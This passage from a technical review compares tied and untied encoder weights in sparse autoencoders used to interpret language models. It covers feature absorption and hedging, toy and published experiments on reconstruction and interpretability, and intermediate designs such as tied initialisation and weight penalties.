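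One of the post's co-authors replied that sparsity gained through absorption is not an improvement, because the goal is to recover the model's own features and sparsity is only a proxy for that. A language model surely represents some common properties, such as "noun", "verb" or "is alphanumeric", and a latent that tracked one of these faithfully would fire often. Another commenter cited Bricken and colleagues' finding about cross-talk and Nanda's cosine measurements as evidence for untying. The co-author answered that absorption would also make the encoder and decoder differ, so a difference between them doesn't show that the latents are better.

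That reply is right about the cosine. If a parent latent excludes $k$ perpendicular children, its encoder is $p - q_1 - \dots - q_k$, and its cosine with the decoder $p$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + k}$. One absorbed child gives 0.71, and three give 0.5, the median Nanda found. This match doesn't show that absorption caused Nanda's result either.

The co-author then asked for a case in which an untied autoencoder finds the correct features and a tied one doesn't. Nobody gave an example, though one reply suggested that toy models tend to be too symmetric for untied weights to be useful. The earlier pair of features with a cosine of 0.6 is an example if they fire independently.

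A third suggestion in the comments was to keep the weights untied, perhaps with a mild penalty on their difference, and to inspect that difference for signs of absorption. The commenter argued that absorption is dangerous mainly when researchers don't know about it. A related suggestion was to list the inputs that score highest along a latent's encoder direction and, separately, along its decoder direction. Inputs that appear only on the decoder list might be exceptions. In the example, $p + q$ scores 1 along the decoder direction $p$ but 0 along the encoder direction, so the comparison would find the inputs the latent misses. But it would also flag inputs where the encoder correctly filters out a different feature that overlaps with $p$.

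### Telling absorption from interference cancelling

Both processes subtract a neighbour from the encoder, but they differ in how much of it they subtract and in whether the latent should have fired. Suppose latent $i$ responds to its own feature with a value of 1, and latent $j$ tracks the neighbour.

| | Interference cancelling | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| How the two features occur | independently, or rarely together | the child brings the parent with it |
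| Latent $i$'s response to the neighbouring feature, $e_i \cdot g_j$ | 0 | −1 |
| Latent $i$ when both features are present | fires at full strength | silent |
| Latent $j$'s decoder direction | the neighbour alone | the neighbour plus feature $i$ |

We can't tell from the weights alone which is happening. The test suggested earlier for interference cancelling checks whether the encoder direction $e_i$ overlaps less with a neighbour's decoder direction $d_j$ than $d_i$ does. In the absorption example, $d_i \cdot d_j = p \cdot (p+q)/\sqrt2 = 0.71$ and $e_i \cdot d_j = (p - q)\cdot(p + q)/\sqrt2 = 0$, so absorption passes the test too. The autoencoder is cancelling the overlap between its two decoder directions, but it created that overlap by adding the parent's direction to the child's decoder column.

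When feature strengths are fixed, the activations aren't enough to identify the true features either. The inputs $p$ and $p + q$ could come from two perpendicular features in a hierarchy, or from two features with a cosine of 0.71 that never occur together. In the second case, the "absorbed" solution is correct. Varying strengths can distinguish the two cases, because if parent and child vary separately, inputs with the child spread out over a plane, whereas a single feature would keep them on a line. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) avoids this complication in its formal model of absorption by assuming that the two strengths stay proportional whenever the features co-occur, so one latent can replace both without changing the reconstruction.

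A researcher therefore needs evidence from outside the autoencoder. The first check is whether the features co-occur in labelled inputs. Counting how often the latents fire together would be misleading, because absorption stops them from doing so. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an S latent should always fire on it.

The second check is whether the child's decoder contains the parent, which requires an independent estimate of the parent's direction, such as a linear probe. Some similarity isn't proof, because related features can overlap without absorption. The ablation of latent 1085 is stronger evidence because it shows that the language model's answer depended on the parent component inside the "short" latent.

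These checks also complicate the base64 example, because a token from a base64 string that encodes ASCII text is still made of letters or digits. If the letter latent is inactive on such a token because the ASCII latent is active, that is closer to absorption than to cancelling interference.

Chanin and colleagues used these checks to measure how often absorption occurs. They find the main latents for a letter, then collect the tokens on which the probe correctly detects the letter but none of those latents activate. They count a token as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and that latent's decoder direction overlaps with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, with higher rates in wider and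 sparser ones.

The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it misses cases where the parent still fires weakly or several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has moved the spelling information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure in SAEBench to cover partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once.

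### Tying in a real language model

After the toy results, *Broken Latents*, a later post by the same group, reports training tied autoencoders on a language model, Gemma-2-2B. These were JumpReLU autoencoders, which set any reading below a learned threshold to zero. They still seemed to suffer from absorption "or something similar". The post gives no absorption rates for them, so it doesn't show whether tying reduced the problem.

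To find out why, the researchers went back to toy data and varied the number of latents. They first used eight latents for four perpendicular features that each fired independently on 20% of inputs. The untied autoencoder learned one feature twice. It also added a latent for two features occurring together, which silenced the separate latents for those features. The reduction is the same as before, from 2 to $\sqrt2$, even though these features had no hierarchy. The tied autoencoder learned each feature once, and the other four latents died. It also recovered the features when one was the parent of two others.

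The result was different when the autoencoder had too few latents, with only five for 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The strongest features were the rarest. When the features were independent, both designs learned the five that contributed most to the reconstruction error. The researchers then chose two of those five and made a sixth feature, too minor to get its own latent, fire whenever either of them did. The tied latents for the two chosen features each absorbed part of the sixth. Each also gained a negative component along the other's feature, probably to keep the reconstruction from including the sixth feature twice when the two chosen features fired together.

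Tied weights failed here even though the latents were all perpendicular to one another. According to the post, tied weights resist absorption because they favor perpendicular latents. That preference helps when each feature has a latent and the features are themselves perpendicular, but it doesn't distinguish a latent for one feature from a latent for a blend of features.

Tying still had one advantage. Because a tied encoder has to contain the same mixture as the decoder, a blended latent fired weakly when the sixth feature occurred alone. Its activations therefore formed several distinct peaks, while those of clean latents formed only one. The researchers used this difference to design an extra penalty that pushes a latent to be perpendicular to any input on which it fires weakly. The penalty recovered the true features in this toy example. In a harder example, where the parent was the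 most important feature, it cleaned up the other latents but left the parent without one. The researchers struggled to make the method work on real language models, perhaps because the peaks there overlap.

### Feature hedging

The blending in the narrow autoencoders has a different cause from absorption. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues call it hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error. When an autoencoder has a latent for only one of two correlated features, it can lower its error by mixing some of the other feature into that latent. Hedging affects the encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, so tying the weights doesn't prevent it.

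The simplest case is a single tied latent without biases. Let its direction be $l = \cos\theta\,p + \sin\theta\,q$, so that $\theta = 0$ is the parent feature itself. The latent reconstructs $x$ as $(l \cdot x)\,l$, and the expected squared error is

$$P_p \sin^2\theta + P_{pq}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

where $P_p$ is the probability of the parent alone and $P_{pq}$ the probability of both features. Near $\theta = 0$ the first term is flat while the second falls, so turning the latent slightly towards the child always reduces the error if the child ever occurs.

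Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for two sets of probabilities. In the first, the parent occurred alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. Solving for the minimum gives $\theta \approx 17°$, where the error is 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a latent that matches the parent exactly. In the second, these probabilities were swapped. The best direction is about 40° from the parent, nearly halfway to the child, and the error falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Adding an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 barely moved the minimum. In both cases the latent at the minimum blends the parent and child, so the autoencoder with the lower loss is worse for recovering the parent feature.

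Hedging also occurs in untied autoencoders. When a single latent had to represent a parent feature active on 25% of inputs and a child feature active on a fifth of those, its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. When the two features were anti-correlated, the latent picked up a negative component of the feature that had no latent of its own. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented hedging only when the features were positively correlated without a strict hierarchy, because only then did mixing in the second feature make the latent fire more often. Adding a second latent restored the correct features for the correlated and anti-correlated pairs, but with a strict hierarchy it allows absorption instead.

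A wider untied autoencoder therefore hedges less but absorbs more. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues used this opposition to improve Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of latents so that the first few must reconstruct the input by themselves. That requirement discourages exceptions in general latents, but each small group hedges, as a narrow autoencoder does. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, giving the inner group a quarter of the outer group's weight in the loss made the two effects nearly cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

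To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been carrying parts of missing features, their decoder directions should lose those parts to the new latents. This happened by more than chance would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case, a new latent for HTML stylesheets drew the largest component from an existing latent for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link stylesheets. These autoencoders had untied weights, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a tied one would hedge, though the toy results give no reason to expect less hedging.

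Even very wide autoencoders seem to miss some of a language model's features. That puts them in the narrow setting, where tied weights can stop a latent from learning hidden exceptions but not from learning blends.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic benchmark that could test both problems at once. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 10,880 of the features in hierarchies, and the autoencoders trained on it had only 4,096 latents. None of the five designs tested is an ordinary tied autoencoder. The closest is matching pursuit, which also uses its decoder directions to encode the input, but subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the input well by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. The Matryoshka design matched the true features best, despite reconstructing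 poorly.

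## Which choice reconstructs better and gives more interpretable latents

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers compare tied and untied autoencoders on real activations by how well they reconstruct those activations and how easily a person or another model can describe their latents. The few direct tests of reconstruction mostly favour untied weights. There is very little direct evidence on interpretability.

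### What the 2023 papers reported

Cunningham and colleagues discuss tied weights in a footnote and a short appendix. In the footnote, they report that tying didn't reduce performance on residual-stream activations but reduced it somewhat on MLP activations. They give no figures and don't say how they measured performance.

According to the appendix, many of the tied autoencoders' latents were dead on MLP activations, except in the early layers. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents alive, but didn't fully solve the problem in the middle and later layers. Neither version had a decoder bias, which helps with activations whose average is far from zero, as MLP activations tend to be. Because both lacked it, the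 comparison isolates the effect of tying the weights.

One possible reason tying would do more harm on MLP activations is that their features overlap more. These activations have just passed through a nonlinearity that removes most negative values, so feature directions may have mostly positive entries. Two long vectors with entries drawn independently from a zero-mean normal distribution have a cosine similarity close to 0. Making every entry positive raises it to about $2/\pi \approx 0.64$, because both vectors then have a large component along the direction that weights all neurons equally. An untied encoder can remove much of that shared component from its rows without changing the decoder columns, but a tied encoder can't. This explanation is a guess, and real feature directions may be much less uniform than these random vectors.

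Bricken and colleagues, working with MLP activations, say that independent encoder weights give the autoencoder "more representational capacity". Their evidence is the angle between encoder directions in cases like the base64 latents. As with the shared bias, they provide no rigorous ablation, and they report no reconstruction error or interpretability score for a tied version. The claim is plausible, since an untied autoencoder can represent everything a tied one can, but they don't say how much untying helps.

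### Why comparing the two papers doesn't help

Comparing the tied autoencoders from one paper with the untied ones from the other can't supply the missing figures, because of the confounds described earlier. Huben reports in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that the untied autoencoders were trained on 800 times as many tokens. The tied paper's appendix gives a range of 5 to 50 million activations, with one to three passes through them. The language models also differ. The tied autoencoders were trained on activations from models with 6 and 24 layers, which have 19 million and 300 million parameters outside their word embeddings. The untied ones were trained on activations from a one-layer model, which Huben estimates has about 200,000 such parameters.

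At least two of the differences in training affect the results. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made latents subjectively sharper and easier to interpret, and that restarting dead latents lowered the loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable. The untied autoencoders had both advantages, as well as a decoder bias, so we would expect them to do better even if tying did no harm. The choice of activations might favor the tied ones, because they mostly worked on the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues saw no harm from tying.

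The published scores aren't on a common scale either. Cunningham and colleagues report that replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the loss rose by $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$. Bricken and colleagues report 79% of loss recovered, a figure that depends on how badly their model performs without its MLP. The interpretability scores came from different models, GPT-3.5 for the tied latents and Claude 2 for the untied ones.

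### Inferring the answer from an untied autoencoder

Direct comparisons of tied and untied autoencoders were still rare in 2024. Researchers more often trained an untied autoencoder, found that its encoder and decoder directions differed, and concluded that untying the weights was useful. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between the two directions, close to the median that Nanda found, and takes this as a sign that untied weights are important.

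The paper also reports that latents whose decoder direction is close to another latent's tend to have a lower cosine similarity between their own encoder and decoder. We would expect this if the encoder is cancelling interference, because a latent with a close neighbour has more interference to cancel.

Absorption also produces this pattern. In the earlier example of a parent and a child feature, it brings the two latents' decoder directions closer together and turns the parent latent's encoder direction away from its decoder direction. Only a comparison with a tied autoencoder can therefore show how much untying the weights helps.

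### Direct tests of reconstruction

Two papers from 2026 compare tied and untied weights. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) is about a weaker constraint and includes tied weights as a side comparison. Brzozowski and Chung trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on residual-stream activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens for each. At matched sparsity, the tied autoencoders reconstructed the activations less well on both models but had fewer dead latents. The paper shows the results as curves and doesn't give a number for the gap.

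*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* gives numbers for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, averaged over three random seeds. Its autoencoders have 4,096 latents for a 512-dimensional residual stream and keep only the 64 largest latent activations on each token. L0 is therefore the same for both designs, and there is no L1 penalty to shrink the activations.

| | Untied | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.342 | 0.388 |
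| Loss recovered | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| Dead latents | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Storage | 16 MB | 8 MB |

The relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the activation. It is 13% higher with tied weights, so the squared error is roughly 29% higher. The standard error across seeds is 0.008 for the tied autoencoder and smaller for the untied one, so the difference of 0.046 in relative error is unlikely to be due to chance.

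The untied reconstruction adds 0.49 to the language model's prediction loss and the tied one adds 0.59, about a fifth more. This difference is only about one percentage point of loss recovered because the scale is so wide. It runs from a loss of 3.44, when nothing is replaced, to 12.73, when zeros replace the activation, so one percentage point is about 0.09 of loss. The zero baseline is worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 10.8.

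This is the best-controlled comparison of the two designs so far. Both autoencoders have the same biases, optimiser and rule for restarting dead latents. The untied encoder also starts as the transpose of its decoder, so the gap comes from what the encoder learns once its weights can differ from the decoder's, not from a better starting point.

This comparison doesn't show why the untied encoder does better. Untying lets training change both the direction and the length of each encoder row, while the tied rows here have a fixed length of 1. With evenly spread features, the best linear encoder row is a shorter copy of the decoder column, so some of the improvement might come from length alone. A version with tied directions and adjustable lengths would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

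The setting is also hard for tied weights. If 64 features are active at strength 1 along random directions in 512 dimensions, the interference on any one reading has a standard deviation of about $0.044 \times \sqrt{64} \approx 0.35$. Each autoencoder also trained on only 200,000 tokens, repeated about six times, so the gap might not be the same size after training on billions of tokens.

The comparison may also be unfair to tying when memory is limited, because the tied autoencoder could have had twice as many latents for the same storage. The author also trained dictionaries at equal parameter counts, such as 1,600 tied latents against 800 untied ones. However, those dictionaries are much smaller than the ones in the main comparison, and the paper discusses only how far they fell short of a third design.

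### Disagreement with the 2023 footnote

Both 2026 papers used residual-stream activations, where Cunningham and colleagues had seen no loss of performance from tying. The most likely explanation for the different results is the width of the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues got their main interpretability results from autoencoders with twice as many latents as dimensions. The ratio is 8 in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, and about 7 and 21 for Brzozowski and Chung's two models. Wider dictionaries tend to split one latent into several with similar decoder directions, as happened with base64, and an independent encoder helps most with such groups. The early experiments may also have been too small to reveal a modest gap. We can't tell without figures for the 2023 result.

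The results on dead latents also conflict. Separate matrices kept more latents alive in 2023, whereas tied weights did so in 2026. The 2023 autoencoders were trained on MLP activations and had no decoder bias, while the 2026 ones were trained on the residual stream and had one. None of these papers tests both designs on both kinds of activation, so either difference could explain the conflict. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, the restarts also keep dead latents rare in both designs, at 0.6% and 0.3%, a difference of about 12 latents out of 4,096.

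### Masked autoencoders change more than the tying

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses the plain tied autoencoder only as a baseline. Its proposed design also ties the weights, but adds a mask that keeps each latent's direction at zero outside $d$ of the 512 coordinates, chosen at random for each latent before training. With $d = 7$, the decoder has 73 times fewer learned values than an unmasked one.

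| Autoencoder | Relative error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, no mask | 0.342 | 0.947 |
| Tied, no mask | 0.388 | 0.937 |
| Tied, $d = 200$ | 0.415 | 0.902 |
| Tied, $d = 50$ | 0.489 | 0.859 |
| Tied, $d = 7$ | 0.541 | 0.817 |

The error rises by 0.199 between the first row and the last. Tying accounts for 0.046 of this increase and the mask for the other 0.153, so comparing only these two rows would greatly overestimate how much tying raises the error.

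This matters because the paper repeats its main experiment on Pythia-160M, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B using only masked and untied autoencoders. The untied ones reconstruct better in nearly every case, but without a plain tied autoencoder we can't say how much of the difference is due to tying. One exception is the last layer of Pythia-70M, where a tied autoencoder with $d = 50$ has an error of 0.341 and the untied one 0.607. This isn't good evidence for tying either, because the untied and masked autoencoders both failed there. The untied one's loss recovered is −0.55, which is worse than replacing the activation with zeros, and the masked one's is only 0.04.

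### Replacing the encoder with a stronger method

A tied autoencoder might reconstruct worse than an untied one because its encoder misidentifies which latents are present, or because it has learned a worse decoder. Freezing the decoders and computing the latents by a stronger method can help separate these causes. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* does this with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the decoder column that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, recomputes the strengths of all the columns picked so far by least squares, and repeats until it has picked 64 columns.

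On Pythia-70M, with a single seed, the relative errors were as follows.

| Autoencoder | Trained encoder | Matching pursuit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, no mask | 0.343 | 0.270 | 21% |
| Tied, $d = 200$ | 0.415 | 0.344 | 17% |
| Tied, $d = 50$ | 0.485 | 0.390 | 20% |
| Tied, $d = 7$ | 0.533 | 0.452 | 15% |

The masked autoencoder's disadvantage seems to come from its decoder, which is unsurprising because the mask restricts it. If the tied encoder were the main weakness, replacing the trained encoders with matching pursuit, a stronger method, should narrow the gap between the masked and untied autoencoders. With $d = 200$ for the masked autoencoder, the gap is 0.072 with the trained encoders and 0.074 with matching pursuit.

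The table doesn't include the plain tied autoencoder. If matching pursuit closed the tied autoencoder's gap of 0.046 with the untied one, we would know that tying had weakened only the encoder and left the decoder intact. Someone who mainly wants the decoder directions could then tie the weights and recover the lost reconstruction quality afterwards. If the gap remained, it would suggest that tying had distorted the decoder directions themselves.

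The test gives some idea of what a tied encoder gets wrong, at least with $d = 7$. One variant picks the 64 latents with the largest readings in a single step, much as the encoder does, and then solves for the best strengths. This lowered the error from 0.570 to 0.546 (the encoder's error was slightly higher in this run than in the table). Picking the latents one at a time instead lowered it to 0.458. So only about a fifth of the improvement came from the single-step variant, which mostly corrects strengths. The rest came from letting each choice depend on the ones before it, which no single-step encoder can do, tied or untied.

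On the larger models, matching pursuit improves the tied autoencoders far more than the untied ones. For layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, it raises loss recovered by 0.040 to 0.118 for the tied, masked autoencoders and by only 0.005 to 0.007 for the untied ones. This difference may not come from tying alone, because the comparison also changes the mask and the size of the dictionary. The masked autoencoders have 16,384 latents, while the untied ones were shrunk to 240 and 816 to match the number of learned values in the masked decoders. In 2,048 dimensions, 816 directions can all be perpendicular, so an encoder has much less interference to deal with.

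The stronger method is too slow to be a practical substitute for either encoder. For the unmasked untied autoencoder, it processed about 200 tokens per second on one GPU, while the trained encoder processed over 2 million.

### Interpretability

Neither 2026 paper rates the interpretability of a plain tied autoencoder's latents. The closest evidence is a test in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, which sampled 25 latents from each of three autoencoders and collected the 15 passages on which each latent fired most strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of each latent's passages from 1 to 5 and tried to name the concept they shared in a few words, without knowing which autoencoder the latent came from.

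| Autoencoder | Mean coherence | Latents given a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, no mask | 3.59 ± 0.19 | 100% |
| Tied, $d = 200$ | 3.72 ± 0.19 | 96% |
| Tied, $d = 7$ | 2.83 ± 0.22 | 84% |

The first two are statistically indistinguishable, but with only 25 latents each, the test could easily miss a meaningful difference. Going by the standard errors, the tied latents with $d = 200$ could be anywhere from 0.4 points less coherent than the untied ones to almost 0.7 points more coherent. The drop at $d = 7$ is real, but the mask seems a much more likely cause than the tying, since the autoencoder with $d = 200$ is also tied and doesn't show the drop.

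The test also couldn't detect absorption, the fault that tying is supposed to prevent, because the judges saw only passages on which a latent fires strongly.

Brzozowski and Chung found that latents in untied autoencoders tend to get higher automated interpretability scores when their dot product $e_i \cdot d_i$ is higher. A unit-length tied autoencoder fixes this dot product at 1 for every latent, so the finding is limited evidence that tying makes latents more interpretable. The correlation is 0.32, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the scores. A dot product near 0 in an untied autoencoder may also simply be a symptom of a latent that failed to learn anything, and fixing the value at 1 may not prevent that failure.

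### Why one score doesn't settle the other

The coherence ratings suggest that better reconstruction does not always come with more interpretable latents. The tied autoencoder with $d = 200$ got about the same rating as the untied one, even though its error was higher (0.415 against 0.342).

Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that smaller dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, but their latents scored about as well for interpretability, even when there were fewer latents than activation dimensions. Better reconstruction can mean that the autoencoder explains more of the activation with latents of the same quality. It can also come with worse latents, as in the toy experiments on hedging, where blending two features lowered the error.

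When an untied autoencoder reconstructs better, there are at least two possible explanations, and reconstruction error alone can't distinguish them. The encoder may be removing interference, in which case the latents are probably more faithful to the network's features. Or the encoder may have learned exceptions that let it represent more with the same number of active latents, which probably makes the latents less faithful.

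In the comments on *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben wrote that he would like to use whichever design proved more interpretable, but that he didn't think the interpretability metrics available at the time were fine-grained and reliable enough to choose between them.

The scoring procedure in his own team's paper illustrates his concern. GPT-4 based each description on five passages, and GPT-3.5 tested it on only ten more, five of them random and five on which the latent fired strongly. The team scored 150 latents for each method, using 640 test tokens per latent. When they used only random passages, the scores were significantly lower, though their latents still scored higher than the alternatives they had tested, such as principal components. The procedure is good enough to distinguish a sparse autoencoder from a much worse method, but it's much less clear that it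 could distinguish two autoencoders whose latents mostly agree and differ in a few exceptions.

The procedure also skipped latents that fired on too few passages. A tied autoencoder with 1,000 usable latents would get the same score as an untied one with 2,000 of the same average quality, even though the untied one explains twice as much. Cunningham and colleagues saw tying reduce the number of living latents on MLP activations, so a comparison of average scores could have hidden tying's main drawback there.

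Random variation between training runs also makes the comparison harder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compares two plain tied autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, using the sets of tokens on which their latents fired. For 68% of the latents in one, no latent in the other fired on even a roughly similar set (the overlap between the two sets was always less than a tenth of their union). Differences between the latents of a tied and an untied autoencoder are therefore weak evidence about the effect of tying unless the experimenter trains several of each.

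A better test needs features that the experimenter knows in advance. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, get these from language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. Such a model is given only the moves, but it represents the board internally, and the experimenter can always work out whether, for example, there is a knight on f3.

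They propose two measures. For *coverage*, they find the latent that best detects each property of the board and average these latents' F1 scores. For *board reconstruction*, they keep every latent whose firing correctly indicates some property at least 95% of the time, and test how much of the board can be recovered from these latents together.

Suppose a latent for "knight on f3" never fires wrongly but misses 20% of the cases because more specific latents have absorbed them. Its F1 score is about 0.89, so coverage falls. Board reconstruction might not fall, because the more specific latents also count as evidence of the knight. If an untied autoencoder did well on board reconstruction but worse than a tied one on coverage, that would suggest absorption. If it did better on both, that would support the argument from interference. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 autoencoders for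 each game, but all four of their training methods use separate encoder and decoder weights, so their results don't include this comparison.

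## Arrangements between tied and independent weights

Some arrangements fall between one shared matrix and two unrelated ones. The most common starts the encoder equal to the decoder and then trains the two separately. Others leave the encoder free except for a penalty or a single constraint on each latent.

### Starting tied, then training freely

In tied initialisation, each decoder column starts as a random direction, and the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. Training then updates the two matrices separately.

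To see why this helps a new latent, take one latent with a unit-length decoder column and a centred input $x$. If the latent fires at strength $f$, the squared error is

$$\lVert x - f d_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2f\,(d_i \cdot x) + f^2$$

If the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder and has no bias, an active latent has $f = d_i \cdot x$. It reconstructs the part of $x$ that lies along $d_i$, so the squared error falls by $f^2$. If $e_i$ and $d_i$ are instead drawn independently, $d_i \cdot x$ is about as likely to be negative as positive when the latent fires. The cross term $-2f(d_i \cdot x)$ in the squared error then averages to zero, and the error rises by $f^2$ on average. Training can reduce this error by making the latent fire less, but once the latent stops firing, it gets no gradient through the ReLU to help it recover.

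In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest latent activations on each input. They counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired in 10 million tokens. In their tests on GPT-2 Small, up to 90% of latents died when nothing was done to prevent it. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from tied initialisation and an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4.

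The 90% and the 7% come from different language models, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of tied initialisation. The ablations on GPT-2 Small are better evidence. With about 2 million latents and $k = 32$, either change alone made the number of dead latents generally fall over training, after an early spike. In a smaller autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, tied initialisation also substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

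Gao and colleagues add that with infinitely many latents, their starting point would already be optimal. The latents with the largest readings would have decoder directions almost parallel to the input, so adding those directions, suitably scaled, would reproduce it. If the encoder and decoder started independently, the latents with the largest readings would have random decoder directions.

An encoder initialized as the decoder's transpose needs a suitable scale when many latents fire at once. In its January 2025 recipe, Anthropic initializes the encoder to $W_e = \tfrac{m}{n} W_d^\top$. The factor $m/n$ offsets the stretch of $n/m$ calculated earlier for a tied autoencoder without its ReLU and biases. Anthropic's initial decoder columns are shorter than unit length, however, so without the ReLU and biases the output would be about a third of the input. For models that reconstruct a different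 vector from the one they read, the recipe draws the encoder's initial weights independently. Anthropic hasn't extensively ablated these choices.

SAEBench's autoencoders also start tied by default. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, the documentation for a training library, recommends searching for the weight scale that gives the lowest initial error, but doesn't specify whether the encoder should start as the decoder's transpose. For attention outputs, which occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions, it also recommends restricting the initial decoder directions to the part of the space that the activations use. A latent pointing mostly outside that part can detect or reconstruct little of the activations, even if its encoder and decoder directions match.

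### Sharing inside the gated encoder

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their gated autoencoder its two encoder paths, a gate and a magnitude path, to avoid shrinkage. The sharing mentioned earlier is between these two paths:

$$f_i = \mathbb{1}\big[g_i \cdot \bar{x} + b_{g,i} > 0\big]\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i}\, g_i \cdot \bar{x} + b_{\text{mag},i}\big)$$

Here $\bar{x} = x - b_d$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both paths use the same direction $g_i$, but each has its own bias, and $e^{r_i}$ lets the magnitude path use a different scale. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate's pre-activations, so it doesn't shrink the magnitude path's estimates. Because a step function has no useful gradient, an auxiliary loss also trains the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder.

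Using two separate encoder matrices would increase the autoencoder's parameter count by about 50%. Sharing the directions adds only $2n$ parameters for $n$ latents, one scale and one extra bias each. It also reduces the two paths to one linear layer followed by a JumpReLU, whose output jumps from zero to a positive value at the threshold.

JumpReLU removes some of the interference between features without changing the encoder's direction. In the earlier example of two features with cosine 0.6, the bias that kept a tied latent from activating on the second feature also reduced its activation on the first to 0.4. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8 gives 0 for the second feature alone and 1 for the first alone. When both are present, however, it gives 1.6 instead of 1, and cancelling that interference still requires an encoder direction different from the decoder's.

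In tests on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, giving the gate and the magnitude path separate directions made performance slightly worse, despite the extra parameters. Removing the scale $e^{r_i}$ also hurt slightly. These results support sharing within the encoder, but they aren't evidence for tying the encoder to the decoder. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard autoencoder's directions and learned only new scales and shifts, they recovered only a small part of the gated design's advantage. Most of that advantage seems to come from learning better encoder and decoder directions.

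### Penalising the size of the weights

An encoder can have useless parts, such as remnants of its random initialization, and a penalty on the size of the weights should remove them. Jedryszek and Crook tested this to get autoencoders trained from different random seeds to learn the same latents. They added either the sum of absolute weights (L1) or the sum of squared weights (L2) to the loss, alongside the usual pressure for sparse activations.

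They began with 1,568 latents trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They called a latent *paired* if its decoder column had a cosine above 0.7, ignoring sign, with any column from another seed. They used a stricter label, *shared*, if one-to-one matchings of the encoders and of the decoders both matched it to the same latent, with both cosines above 0.7. The table gives shared latents as a percentage of those still alive.

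| Start and decoder | Weight penalty | Paired | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | 3.57% | 0.00% |
| Tied start, constrained decoder | none | 48.28% | 1.74% |
| Independent | L2 | 7.38% | 2.90% |
| Tied start, constrained decoder | L2 | 42.88% | 22.50% |

The rise from 3.57% to 48.28% followed two changes made together, tied initialisation and unit-length decoder columns, so it can't be attributed to tied initialisation alone. The low 1.74% beside it suggests that the decoders agreed across seeds much more than the encoders did. This may be because MNIST's border pixels are black in nearly every image, so the encoder weights on those pixels keep much of their random initial values. An L2 penalty shrinks such weights, which would help explain why it raised the shared fraction so sharply while the paired fraction fell slightly.

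On Pythia-70M, every run used tied initialisation and unit-length decoder columns, so only the L2 penalty varied. The runs trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the layer 3 residual stream. Adding the penalty raised shared latents from under 2% of live latents to about 35%.

With the penalty, however, most latents died. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 latents were alive, compared with all 16,384 without the penalty, where a latent counts as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder is above 0.1. The number of shared latents rose much less than their percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

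Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering by adding a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model generated text. They sampled 300 live latents from each autoencoder and tested those with valid automatic descriptions on three prompts each. GPT-5.1 judged whether the steered text was more closely related to the description than the unsteered text was. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it.

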